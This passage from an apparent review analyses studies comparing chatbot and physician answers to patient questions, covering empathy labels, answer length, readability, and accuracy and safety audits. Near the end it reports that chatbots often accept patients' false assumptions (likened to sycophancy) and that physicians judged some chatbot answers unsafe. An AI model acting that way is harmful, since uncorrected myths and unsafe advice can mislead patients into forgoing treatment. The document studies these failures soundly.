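The paper's overall empathy averages are also hard to reconcile with its other figures. Across all labels, the chatbot's answers averaged 3.25 and the physicians' 2.60, yet the chatbot's answers averaged at least 3.30 under each label. The chatbot leads either way, but by 0.65 points in the overall averages instead of about one point.

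### Other label experiments and disclosed AI help

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) also found that an AI label lowered ratings. In two experiments, 2,280 people read the same advice on quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux, which GPT-3.5 had drafted and a physician had edited. Participants were told that a physician, an AI, or a physician working with an AI had written it.

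Advice labeled as a physician's scored higher for empathy and reliability than advice with either of the other two labels, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation in the first experiment. In the second, participants were also less willing to follow advice if they thought AI had been involved. Only 9.4% of participants in the second experiment were excluded for failing to remember the label, so selective dropout probably doesn't explain the label effect in general.

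The labels did not affect how easy participants found the advice to understand. Reis and colleagues took this as a sign that participants had not marked down everything about the advice labeled as AI, as they would under a strong halo effect. Participants were also about equally likely to save a link to the fictitious service that had supposedly produced the advice (19.3% with the physician label and 18.5% with the AI label).

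Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, attributed advice to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. The 1,502 American participants found advice attributed to the human nurse most credible. But whether the advice matched common sense mattered about as much as the label, and sometimes more. Participants were more doubtful of accurate but surprising advice, especially about chest discomfort. Lay ratings of quality should therefore be treated with caution, since people can rate a correct answer lower because it is unexpected.

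Results on emotional support are less consistent. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* describes nine studies by Rubin and colleagues, in which 6,282 participants found identical AI-written replies more empathic when they believed a person had written them. Howcroft and colleagues cite a study of online support chats in which AI-assisted replies lost their advantage once users learned that AI was involved. But Richter and colleagues describe four experiments in which participants found AI messages more compassionate than expert counsellors' even when they knew the source. People may feel deceived if they learn about the AI only afterwards, rather than from a label at the start.

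Hospitals that let a chatbot draft replies will usually have a clinician check them. In the experiments by Reis and colleagues, however, advice credited to both a physician and an AI scored no better than advice credited to the AI alone. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* showed 1,276 adults a description of a physician and varied whether the description mentioned AI. Empathy ratings were 4.00 when it didn't mention AI and 3.80 when it said the physician used AI only for administration. Neither study gave patients a reply from their own doctor with a note saying that AI had drafted it. Patients who already trust their doctor might not mind, or might feel more let down than a stranger would.

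### What the chatbot's answers contained

To find out what participants had been responding to, Ruben and colleagues had 11 undergraduate assistants score the AskDocs answers on 13 features, from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). The assistants didn't know who or what had written the answers. The last column of the table shows the average gap between chatbot and physician scores, divided by how much that gap varied between questions.

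| Feature | Chatbot | Physicians | Standardised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seems hurried | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |
| Personalised, active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Encourages follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| Structured response | 2.04 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Biomedical information | 2.07 | 1.51 | 1.28 |
| Non-judgmental language | 2.15 | 1.58 | 0.84 |
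| Validation of feelings or concern | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| Reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |

The physicians' answers also contained slightly more directive language, and the two sources used equal amounts of jargon.

The physicians' answers seemed more rushed than the chatbot's and offered less information and guidance. The gaps in validation and reassurance, which most people would call a warm tone, were much smaller.

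Some of these features, such as praise for seeking help, are clearly style, because deleting them would not change the medical advice. Biomedical information is clearly substance, and so is encouraging follow-up, because knowing when to see a doctor may be the most useful part of an answer. The others are harder to classify. Coders counted step-by-step guidance and a clear breakdown of what to do as part of structure, so an answer could score higher because it was better organised or because it contained a plan. Active listening could mean using the details of a question to reach a better answer or merely repeating them. An answer may seem hurried because it is curt or because the physician left things out.

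An exchange in the paper shows how these features can mislead. A 28-year-old whose cardiologist suspected a narrowed aorta had read that people with the untreated condition live to 35 on average, and was terrified. ChatGPT's answer had more phrases acknowledging the fear. It said the anxiety was understandable, explained the condition and suggested a mental health professional, but never addressed the figure of 35. The physician gave the patient reasons to be less afraid, explaining that the figure described people who never get treated, that the patient probably had none of the serious complications yet, and that treatment could prolong life.

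Ruben and colleagues also tested how well the coded features predicted participants' empathy ratings. They first grouped features that tended to occur together. One group, which they called relationship-oriented, included validation, reassurance and active listening. They then used regression to estimate how ratings changed with each group while the others stayed the same.

The groups of features explained 62% of the variance in empathy ratings among the physicians' answers, but only 22% among the chatbot's. An answer's scores on these features therefore predicted its empathy rating fairly well for physicians, but much less well for the chatbot. One likely reason is that the physicians' replies ranged from a curt sentence to a careful explanation, and both coders and participants would notice that difference. The chatbot's empathy ratings also varied less, which tends to weaken such predictions.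 A regression on only 65 answers also fits some noise, and a standard correction for this lowers the figures to about 60% and 17%.

Relationship-oriented language predicted higher empathy ratings for both chatbots' and physicians' answers. Technical content (biomedical information and jargon) did not significantly predict ratings for either. Physicians' answers with more structure and more encouragement to follow up were rated as more empathetic. Readers may take practical help as a sign that the author cares, which would be a reasonable inference about a person.

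Like the correlations in the AskDocs study, each regression covers answers from only one source, so neither explains the chatbot's lead. They also predict only empathy, so they can't show whether relationship-oriented language raised the ratings of medical quality.

### Emotional content and readability

Even answers that readers find empathetic may consist mostly of neutral information. In May 2025, Burns, Bice and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 questions from a website where people pay physicians for answers (*Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, 2026). Two coders classified each sentence in the answers as neutral or as expressing one of six emotions. Neutral sentences were the most common kind in all 100 physician answers and in 99 of the 100 answers from each chatbot.

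The chatbots' answers contained a wider range of emotion. Thirteen of the physicians' answers contained no emotion, which was very rare in the chatbots' answers. But not all of the extra emotion was comforting. Compared with the physicians' answers, Gemini's more often had fear as the second most common emotion, and GPT-4o's less often had hope in that position. Nobody rated these answers for empathy, so the study doesn't show how many warm sentences an answer needs before readers notice the warmth.

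The chatbots' answers were also harder to read, according to a standard formula that estimates the years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade level = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A text with 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word has a reading level of about grade 8. The physicians' answers averaged grade 9.2, GPT-4o's 9.9 and Gemini's 11.3. All three averages were above the level the American Medical Association recommends for patient materials, which is grade 6 or below.

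The readability formula doesn't measure whether an explanation makes sense. Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026), in *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, used 50 questions from the same website and found an average reading grade level of 17.6 for GPT-5's answers and 12.5 for the physicians'. Patients still rated GPT-5's answers slightly easier to understand, 4.80 to 4.70 out of 5. The researchers had prompted GPT-5 to use a formal, scientific tone. When they asked for simple language instead, its average fell to about grade 13. A chatbot's readability therefore depends heavily on its instructions, and a low grade level is unlikely to explain why people like its answers.

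### Does warmth raise ratings of medical quality?

In the experiment by Ruben and colleagues, the chatbot's answers scored higher for both empathy and quality, as in the AskDocs and diabetes studies. It is again unclear whether the tone made the information seem better.

The physician label raised the quality score of identical text by 0.12 to 0.25 points, so quality ratings don't depend on content alone. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since a medical qualification is a reason to expect accurate information, and a much stronger one than a sympathetic sentence.

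Competence may also make a chatbot seem warmer. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) varied a model's warmth and competence separately. Raising competence from the lowest level to the middle one increased perceived warmth by 1.1 points, while raising warmth itself increased it by 1.75 points. The results don't list an effect of warmth on perceived competence. If the same is true of medical answers, chatbots' higher empathy ratings could come partly from their answers being more helpful.

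Several experiments have varied the tone of health advice. In *Should Machines Express Sympathy and Empathy?* (2018), 158 people read a conversation with a health chatbot and another 88 chatted with one. They preferred advice with sympathy or empathy to advice alone. But Penn State reported that participants who thought machines could have emotions reacted badly to a chatbot that expressed them.

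Ouyang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*, showed participants mock-up screens from a medical chatbot, with and without an empathic response. Participants trusted the empathic version more and were more willing to use it. But the researchers defined an empathic response as including action-oriented help, so that version may have offered more than sympathy. Trust can also rise without any change in how good someone thinks the medical information is.

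Barone and colleagues came closer to the necessary test by having language models rewrite expert-written answers in clearer language and a supportive tone, without adding information or changing the meaning. For answers from US government health websites, patients' average trust rose from 2.5 out of 5 to between 4.5 and 4.7. Medical experts gave the originals 5 for accuracy and the rewrites between 4 and 5. For physicians' answers from a paid website, patients' trust rose from 4.6 to between 4.75 and 4.95, while the experts' accuracy scores fell from 5 to 3.

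This suggests that patients can trust an answer more after it has become less accurate. But the experts' scores are weak evidence. The accuracy score of 3 has a standard deviation of 2.83, which is what one score of 5 and one of 1 would produce, so it may reflect a disagreement between just two experts. The rewriting also made the answers clearer, which may be why patients trusted them more.

Changing only the tone is difficult, especially if a language model does the editing. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to make medical replies "empathic", "high empathic" or "extreme empathic". The edited replies contained 1.45, 2.24 and 2.41 times as many factual statements as the originals. The precision of those statements was 13 percentage points lower with the strongest instruction than with the mildest. A rater who preferred the warmest version might be responding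 to the extra information, some of which was wrong.

None of these experiments had clinicians rate the medical quality of answers that differed only in tone. Researchers could do this by adding two sympathetic sentences to one copy of a physician's reply and two neutral sentences of the same length, with no medical content, to another. They would check that the facts matched, then have different clinicians rate each version for quality. If the sympathetic version scored higher, warmth would have raised the rating. They could then compare the increase with the gap of about 0.9 points in quality that Ruben and colleagues found between the chatbot's and the physicians' answers. An increase of 0.5, for example, would explain more than half of that gap.

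## How much of the preference answer length explains

Length is the easiest confounder to measure, but judging whether an evaluator was wrong to prefer the longer answer is harder. The extra words may add useful facts, only make the answer look thorough, or make the advice harder to find.

On AskDocs, ChatGPT's answer about bleach was longer partly because it gave useful instructions for rinsing the eye. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses* (Vedder, Blank and colleagues, 2025) includes a long answer that is less impressive. A patient who had had weight-loss surgery asked about taking the antibiotic cefuroxime for an ear infection. The human expert wrote that some of these operations reduce the absorption of medicines, but that cefuroxime should still work well enough. GPT-4o's answer was about 50% longer and didn't mention absorption. Its advice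 to check for allergies, follow the instructions and watch for side effects was good, but would apply to almost any drug.

Another AskDocs exchange shows how a longer answer can delay the advice. Someone with a lump on the penis asked whether to go to an emergency department, a walk-in clinic or a doctor's appointment. The physician replied in 54 words that it was not an emergency and that the person should book the first available appointment. ChatGPT took about 90 words to address where to go, and its answer then depended on pain, discomfort and whether the lump was changing. It also suggested a swollen lymph node, while the physician wrote that there are no glands in that area. All three evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer and gave it 5 out of 5 for quality. They may have liked that it addressed the person's fear of cancer, which the physician's reply ignored.

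Patients may also struggle to use a long answer. Burns and colleagues suggested that because their chatbots' answers were difficult, patients might lose some of the benefit of the added detail.

Adjusting for length can remove real differences in quality along with bias, because length and content are connected. Suppose a chatbot lists six warning signs and a physician lists two. The chatbot's answer is longer because it contains more medical information, and holding length constant removes some of the credit for the four extra signs. A lead that disappears after adjustment could therefore have reflected better answers.

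### Longer physician replies on AskDocs

To check the role of length, Ayers and colleagues looked separately at exchanges with longer physician replies. Evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer 78.6% of the time overall, but only 71.4% when the physician's reply was longer than the median and 62.0% when it was in the longest quarter.

Log-odds put these rates on the same scale as the Bradley–Terry formula:

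log-odds = ln(share for ChatGPT ÷ share for physicians)

An even split has a log-odds of 0, and a log-odds of 1 corresponds to a one-point gap in reward. The overall preference rate of 78.6% gives a log-odds of ln(78.6 ÷ 21.4), or about 1.30. The 62.0% rate for the longest quarter of replies gives ln(62.0 ÷ 38.0), or about 0.49. Approximate rates for the shorter replies can also be calculated from the published figures.

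| Physician's reply | Choices for ChatGPT | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter half | about 86% (calculated) | 1.8 |
| Third quarter by length | about 81% (calculated) | 1.5 |
| Longest quarter | 62.0% | 0.49 |
| All replies | 78.6% | 1.30 |

Measured in log-odds, ChatGPT's lead over the longest quarter of physicians' replies was about 60% smaller than its overall lead. Most of the drop came between the second-longest quarter and the longest.

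The drop could be larger than the effect of length itself, so it does not show that length explains 60% of the preference. Physicians who wrote more had probably also thought more about the question and included more useful information. They may also have written at length on particular kinds of question.

It could also understate the effect of length, because the lengths were never matched. The longest quarter of physicians' replies began at about 62 words, while three quarters of ChatGPT's answers were longer than 168 words. Given the published quartiles and the physicians' overall average of 52 words, their longest quarter can't have averaged more than about 175 words and probably averaged far fewer. ChatGPT's answers averaged 211. Nobody knows whether ChatGPT's lead would have kept shrinking if the physicians' replies had been as long.

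The 62.0% is also uncertain. Ayers and colleagues gave it a 95% confidence interval of 54.0% to 69.3%, again treating three judgments of the same exchange as independent. The longest quarter contained only about 50 exchanges, so if the three evaluators had always agreed, the interval would run from about 48% to 75%, which includes an even split.

In a study of drug queries by Krichevsky and colleagues, evaluators almost always preferred a hospital service's replies to ChatGPT's longer answers, which the researchers noted were similar in length to those on AskDocs. The study's definition of quality, which included leaving out irrelevant and redundant information, may have contributed to this preference, but ChatGPT's mistakes about drugs are a likelier reason. Length may matter more when both answers seem medically acceptable.

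### Adjusting for word count in the diabetes study

Guo and colleagues used regression to examine length across all the answers in their study of GPT-5.1 and diabetes clinicians. Leaving out the terms for individual raters and answers, the model has this form:

score = a + b × C + c × W + d × C × W

C is 1 for a chatbot's answer and 0 for a clinician's, and W is the number of words in the answer. Each extra word changes the expected score by c for a clinician's answer and by c + d for a chatbot's. When both answers have W words, the chatbot's expected lead is b + d × W.

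Word count was not significantly associated with overall quality scores for either the chatbot or the clinicians. Each additional 100 words was associated with a score about 0.07 points higher for the chatbot and about 0.06 points lower for the clinicians. The chatbot averaged 4.37 points with 211 words, and the clinicians 3.58 with 73. The chatbot's actual lead was 0.78 points. The averages and slopes imply that it would lead by about 0.69 points if both wrote 73 words, and by about 0.87 if both wrote 211.

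Even if the chatbot's true slope were at the top of its 95% confidence interval, the chatbot would still lead by about 0.5 points at 73 words. Length would then account for a little over a third of its overall lead.

These estimates rely on few suitable answers. The standard deviation of the chatbot's word counts was 55, so a 73-word answer would be about 2.5 standard deviations shorter than its average. The estimate at that length assumes that the trend among the chatbot's much longer answers continues in a straight line. If raters penalise a chatbot only when it writes fewer than 100 words, this regression could easily miss the penalty.

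One clinician, who averaged 191 words per answer, probably wrote most of the clinicians' long answers. The other five must have averaged about 49 words. The length analysis didn't adjust for which clinician wrote each answer, so it couldn't separate the effect of length from the effects of the first clinician's other habits.

This could explain an odd result for empathy, the only criterion on which length had a significant effect. Among the clinicians' answers, each additional 100 words was associated with an empathy score about 0.24 points lower. If the clinician who wrote the longest answers also wrote less warmly, scores would fall with length even if raters didn't mind long answers. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that length and style may still have shaped the ratings. In the journal version, *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*,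 they described the answers' source, style and structure as closely entangled.

The same clinician's answers are the closest the study comes to a comparison at equal length, and the chatbot scored higher on those 24 questions too. This suggests that length wasn't the whole reason for the chatbot's lead. The evidence is limited because it comes from one person's writing, but it requires less extrapolation than the regression does.

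Regression would be even less useful for Med-PaLM 2, because the longest physician answer in Singhal and colleagues' subset was shorter than most of the model's answers.

### When extra words seem to help

Studies that compare only models' answers disagree about whether longer ones are better. In *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria*, assessors rated answers about when a patient with hip osteoarthritis should have a hip replacement. With each doubling of an answer's length, the odds of a higher accuracy rating rose about 16-fold, or about 10-fold after adjusting for which model wrote it. Long answers may have created a halo effect on ratings of completeness, according to the paper. The same effect could explain some of the association with accuracy, because a short answer can be perfectly accurate.

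*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) reports almost no relationship between answer length and score. A language model scored five other models' answers against physicians' replies to the same patients. The physicians' replies averaged 62 words, and the models' answers were 3.7 to 6.2 times as long. Length was unrelated to score for GPT-5's answers and had a very weak negative correlation with score (−0.09) for GPT-4o's.

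The starting lengths may explain the difference. In the hip study, GPT-4 averaged 62 words and GPT-4o 78, so another sentence could supply a missing criterion for surgery. GPT-5 averaged 386 words in *ThReadMed-QA*, where another sentence is less likely to add anything the patient needs. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different questions and scoring methods. If it is right, physicians could gain a lot by lengthening their answers from 50 words to 100, while a chatbot might lose little by shortening its answers from 250 words to 200.

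### A preference model with a length term

The Bradley–Terry formula can include length directly:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + β × L))

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two sources, meaning how often evaluators would choose each one's answers if length played no part. L is the difference in length between the answers, positive when A's is longer and 0 when they are equal. The coefficient β measures how strongly length affects the choice. Fitting the formula to many choices estimates the strengths and β together.

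*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a formula of this kind to compare language models. On the researchers' website, clinicians enter a medical question, read answers from two randomly chosen models, and pick one, declare a tie or reject both. By November 2025, the researchers had collected 1,571 judgments on 12 models. To calculate L, they divided the difference between the two answers' character counts by their sum, then rescaled the result so that one unit was one standard deviation. They added similar terms for bold text, lists, headings and citations.

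Clinicians tended to choose longer answers, with a median of 4,386 characters for preferred answers and 3,804 for the others. But in the full statistical model, the coefficient for length was only 0.118 (95% confidence interval −0.073 to 0.322). At that value, if two models were equally strong, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 53% of the time. At the top of the interval, it would win 58%.

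Bold text had a clearer effect. Its coefficient was 0.631, enough to raise a 50% win rate to about 65%. The coefficient for lists was −0.399. Adjusting for all five features barely changed the models' ratings (the correlation between adjusted and unadjusted ratings was 0.96), although Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking dropped from first place to third.

Length may have influenced clinicians more than its small coefficient suggests. Longer answers often contain more bold phrases, so the formula may attribute part of length's effect to formatting. If a model consistently writes more than its rivals, the formula can also count the effect of that extra length in the model's strength, s, instead of in β.

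Clinicians gave a reason for about a tenth of their choices, and they cited depth and detail most often, ahead of accuracy. Wu and colleagues inferred that clinicians meant something more specific than length. That is plausible, since one clinician complained that an answer was unwieldy and wanted a brief one. But clinicians made half of their choices in 55 seconds or less. Two answers of about 4,000 characters each contain well over 1,000 words, which would take most people about five minutes to read. Many clinicians must have skimmed, and bold text makes an answer easier to skim.

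MedArena also can't show how much length would matter if clinicians compared a physician's 50-word reply with a chatbot's 200-word answer. The rejected answers on the site were already about 600 words long, and clinicians may care much less about the difference between 600 words and 700.

Researchers could use the same formula to compare a chatbot with physicians, but they would need more variation in length than AskDocs provides. The overall log-odds of choosing ChatGPT's answer there was 1.30. If ChatGPT's answer were longer by the same proportion every time, a strength advantage of 1.30 with no length effect would fit the choices as well as an advantage of 0.30 with a length effect of 1.00. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need pairs in which the physician's answer is at least as long as the chatbot's.

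### Asking a model to write more or less

Prompts can make a model's answers vary in length when its ordinary answers do not. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max to interpret 406 clinical cases. Each model answered every case three times, once when asked for a concise but complete interpretation, once when asked simply for an interpretation, and once when asked for a detailed interpretation.

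DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 506 Chinese characters with the concise prompt to about 1,905 with the detailed one, and Qwen's grew from about 824 to about 2,519. A Chinese character carries much more meaning than an English letter. A language model checked the answers against lists of points that physicians had written for each case. Each answer's score, from 0 to 1, was the share of available points it earned, but an answer with a critical safety error scored 0 for that case.

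Scores rose by 0.058 per 1,000 extra characters, so DeepSeek gained roughly 0.08 between the concise and detailed versions. This gain is modest but useful, given that the ten models in the benchmark scored between 0.18 and 0.45 on cases built from real laboratory reports.

This method keeps the model and the question the same, which wasn't possible with the AskDocs subsets or the diabetes regression. But asking for more detail changes what a model includes as well as how much it writes. Zhao and colleagues pointed out that their result combines both effects. The physicians' lists consisted of specific medical points, so some of the gain probably came from better coverage.

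The benchmark included no physicians' answers and no human preferences. A patient might prefer the concise version even though it earned fewer points. Researchers could test this by showing some evaluators a physician's answer alongside the concise version, and others the same physician's answer alongside the detailed one.

### Comparisons at similar lengths

A word limit is a simpler solution, but it doesn't guarantee equal lengths. *Assessing Empathy in Large Language Models with Real-World Physician-Patient Interactions* (2024) collected 491 questions from prostate cancer patients and told ChatGPT to answer with empathy in no more than 100 words. The researchers added the limit because ChatGPT's first answers were much longer than the physicians'. With the limit, ChatGPT's answers averaged 104 words and the physicians' averaged 78. ChatGPT's were still a third longer, which is a far smaller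 gap than on AskDocs, but an evaluator could still notice it.

Answer length also varies between models under the same word limit. In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), a study of psychiatric questions, ChatGPT and a specialised model called MIND were both told to stay below 100 words. ChatGPT averaged 45 words and MIND 84. Such a limit could reverse the usual problem by making a chatbot's answer shorter than a physician's.

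*Cancer-Myth* (2025) describes a comparison in which models were instructed to match the length of human answers, but those answers came from medical social workers, not physicians.

The closest matches with human writing are in the Croatian eye clinic study, which compared doctors' discharge notes with GPT-5's, and in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, which compared people's literature reviews with models'.

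The chatbots did not have their usual lead in either comparison, as one would expect if answer length had produced that lead in other studies. However, the answers also matched in layout, and in the Croatian comparison they matched in medical content, which could also have reduced the lead. The results do show that evaluators don't always prefer a modern chatbot's answer when it is no longer than the human one.

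### What patients think of the length

Vedder and colleagues asked readers directly about length. They collected 200 questions about weight-loss surgery from patients in Germany and had GPT-4o and two specialists answer them. Another specialist corrected the few answers with problems. 189 patients, who didn't know the source of the answers, each received ten questions with both sets of answers. They rated the length from 1 (far too short) to 5 (far too long), with 3 as the ideal.

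| Patients' average rating | Physicians | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Length (3 is ideal) | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Completeness | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Empathy | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Clarity | 4.6 | 4.8 |

The physicians' answers were somewhat too short for these patients and GPT-4o's were slightly too long. On average, GPT-4o's answers were 0.4 points from the ideal length and the physicians' were 0.6. GPT-4o's advantage on length was small, but patients preferred its answers 64.9% of the time and the physicians' 18.5%, and had no preference otherwise. Excluding ties, patients preferred GPT-4o's answers about 78% of the time, almost the same as ChatGPT's share on AskDocs.

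These patients may have accepted slightly more text than they wanted to get an answer they considered complete, but they did not simply favor the longest answer. The averages don't show whether patients who found GPT-4o's answers too long were less likely to choose them.

The paper gives average lengths of 262 characters for the physicians' answers and 607 for GPT-4o's. Those figures give the easy, medium and hard groups equal weight, although 97 questions were easy and only 13 were hard. Weighting each question equally gives about 228 and 584 characters, or roughly 35 and 85 German words. Patients therefore found even fairly short chatbot answers a little long. They might have found ChatGPT's 211-word answers on AskDocs excessive, though the questions there were much more detailed, averaging 180 words.

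The physicians wrote 162 characters for easy questions and 345 for hard ones. Patients' ratings of the physicians' answers rose from 2.3 to 2.6 for length and from 3.3 to 3.6 for completeness. Patients still rated GPT-4o's answers to the hard questions as much more complete, at 4.6, but those answers were nearly twice as long as the physicians', so the comparison has the same problem as the longest quarter on AskDocs.

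### Varying length on purpose

To determine how much of the preference is due to length, researchers would need to independently vary who writes an answer and how long it is. Physicians and a chatbot could each write two answers to every question, one of about 60 words and one of about 200. Evaluators would then choose between answers from all four combinations of author and length, with different evaluators seeing different answers to the same question.

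The table shows the share of choices the chatbot would win under three explanations. All three predict the usual finding that evaluators prefer a long chatbot answer to a short physician answer. In the mixed case, the chatbot has an advantage of 0.5 in log-odds at equal length, and whichever answer is longer gains 0.8.

| Chatbot's answer | Physician's answer | Only length matters | Length doesn't matter | Both matter |
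|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 60 words | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| 200 words | 200 words | 50% | 79% | 62% |
| 60 words | 60 words | 50% | 79% | 62% |
| 60 words | 200 words | 21% | 79% | 43% |

Most existing studies have tested only the first row. Real results could be less clear-cut, because a chatbot might be better at using 200 words while physicians might be better at choosing what to put in 60. The second and third rows would then differ.

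Having evaluators rate two more versions of the answers would help separate the effect of useful content from that of apparent thoroughness. An editor could shorten the chatbot's answer without removing any medical facts and lengthen the physician's without adding any. If evaluators preferred the padded physician's answer to the original, they would be rewarding length alone. If they rated the shortened chatbot answer as highly as the full one, its facts would matter more than its length. Clinicians who took no part in the ratings would need to check that the facts had stayed the same.

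Getting physicians to write long answers may be the hardest part of an experiment that compares them with a chatbot at equal length. Guo and colleagues' clinicians wrote far less than the suggested length. Vedder and colleagues' specialists spent an average of less than a minute on an easy question and about two minutes on a hard one. The experiment would have to pay physicians for more time than they normally have. It would test whether they can match a chatbot at the same length, but a patient choosing between a chatbot and a busy doctor would still be comparing a long answer with a short one.

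If evaluators truly preferred the chatbot's answers 62% of the time at equal length, about 135 questions with one choice each would be enough to give researchers an 80% chance of distinguishing that rate from an even split. They would need more questions to measure how the rate changes between combinations. They would also need enough evaluators that one person's taste for long answers couldn't determine the result.

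## Accuracy and harm checked apart from preference

An experiment that controlled length perfectly could show why evaluators choose an answer, but not whether the answer is correct. Researchers have to check accuracy separately and compare the results with readers' judgments. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) did this at MIT with 300 online participants in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

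For their preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), the researchers took 150 questions with doctors' answers from HealthTap, a website where physicians reply to patients. They had GPT-3, an older model than the ones behind ChatGPT, answer the same questions. Four physicians then judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, answering yes, maybe or no. An answer counted as high in accuracy if nobody said no and at most two said maybe, and as low if most of the verdicts were maybe or no. Of the GPT-3 answers, 56% were high in accuracy and 44% were low.

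The participants saw a mixture of 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy AI answers and 30 doctors' answers. In the first experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They did about as well as chance, guessing correctly 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for high-accuracy AI answers and 50% for low-accuracy ones. In the second experiment, another 96 people rated the answers without knowing the source.

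| Participants' judgment | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Completeness and satisfaction (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Average length in words | 44 | 40 | 47 |

The high-accuracy AI answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' on validity, trustworthiness and completeness. The low-accuracy AI answers scored slightly higher than the doctors' on every rating, but those differences could be due to chance. Participants trusted the high-accuracy answers slightly more than the low-accuracy ones, by 0.20 points, which is about the same as the gap between the low-accuracy answers and the doctors'.

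Clarity might explain these ratings, because participants found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand than the doctors'. Writing errors may be one reason. In one printed example, a doctor's advice about taping fingers contains several typing errors and a bracket that never closes. Length can't explain the ratings, because the AI answers were no longer than the doctors'.

Physicians sorted only GPT-3's answers by accuracy, so some of the doctors' answers may have been wrong too. Those physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers they sorted. When six other physicians judged both sets blind, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Three of the original four rated the AI answers much lower. The two panels were different people, so knowing the source may not explain the whole difference, but some "low-accuracy" answers may have been no worse than the doctors'.

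Still, whether these readers liked an answer had little to do with how accurate physicians thought it was. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a small study of later models, found a similar pattern. Five physicians' ratings differed clearly between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while ten laypeople rated all three favourably with little difference between them. Laypeople found the ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate, if anything, harder to understand. For Gemini, however, greater accuracy did go with greater trust.

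### False assumptions in patients' questions

Physicians are better able to notice errors, but their overall scores can also hide a serious fault. *Cancer-Myth* began with 25 questions about treatment and side effects from the website of CancerCare, a support organisation. Three cancer physicians scored four answers to each question without knowing the source of each answer. GPT-4-Turbo averaged 4.13 out of 5, Gemini 1.5 Pro 3.91, Llama 3.1 3.57 and the human answers 3.20. Medical social workers, not physicians, wrote the human answers, although the researchers had picked questions that required medical expertise.

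The physicians also noticed that the models often answered as if a patient's mistaken belief were true. In the paper's main example, a person says that their 70-year-old mother has advanced lymphoma and that her companions have told her there will be no treatment, then asks what to expect. The model responds with sympathy and a reasonable description of palliative care, which aims at comfort instead of cure. But it never mentions that some advanced lymphomas are curable, so a family that relied on the answer might not ask about treatment.

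The researchers collected 994 common myths about cancer and had language models write patient questions that assumed a myth was true. They kept the questions on which a model failed to notice the false assumption. Physicians checked 888 of these and approved 585. As scored by a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro fully corrected the assumption in 27.2% of the approved questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 19.8%, GPT-4-Turbo in 15.4% and GPT-4o in 5.8%.

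These rates don't show how often the models would mislead ordinary patients, because the researchers had selected the questions for being difficult. If each of the three runs produced three questions per myth, as planned, there were about 2,980 questions per run before selection. GPT-4o failed outright on 868 of the questions in its own run (roughly 29%), Claude on 429 (14%) and Gemini on 393 (13%). These rates are still high, but the questions were designed to contain a trap.

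Answers that fail in this way can still get good ratings because the fault is an omission. Every sentence about palliative care may be accurate, kind and clearly written, so a rater who scores the text in front of them will find little to mark down. Most questions also contain no false assumption, so a model that never corrects anyone could still have a high average. GPT-4-Turbo had the best average of the three models that the physicians rated, but Gemini corrected false assumptions nearly twice as often.

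The paper compares this failure with sycophancy. It would be hard to remove using patients' preference ratings, because the patient who holds the false belief is the person least likely to notice that it went uncorrected. The benchmark tested only AI systems, so it doesn't show how often physicians or social workers would have caught the same mistakes.

### A physician audit of chatbot answers

Physicians can also check answers for specific faults. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, put 222 questions about internal medicine, women's health and pediatrics to four public chatbots between September and December 2024. Ninety-one of the questions came from HealthSearchQA, which also supplied most of the questions for Med-PaLM 2, and the researchers collected the rest in the same way. They used only questions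 that asked for advice, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?", because people are more likely to act on the answers.

Fifteen physicians judged the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They called an answer acceptable if it was as good as a written answer from a board-certified physician in the relevant specialty, and problematic if it was not. They marked a problematic answer as unsafe if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it.

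| Chatbot | Problematic | Unsafe | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.6% | 5.0% | 4.02 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 7.7% (calculated from the published test statistic) | 3.81 |
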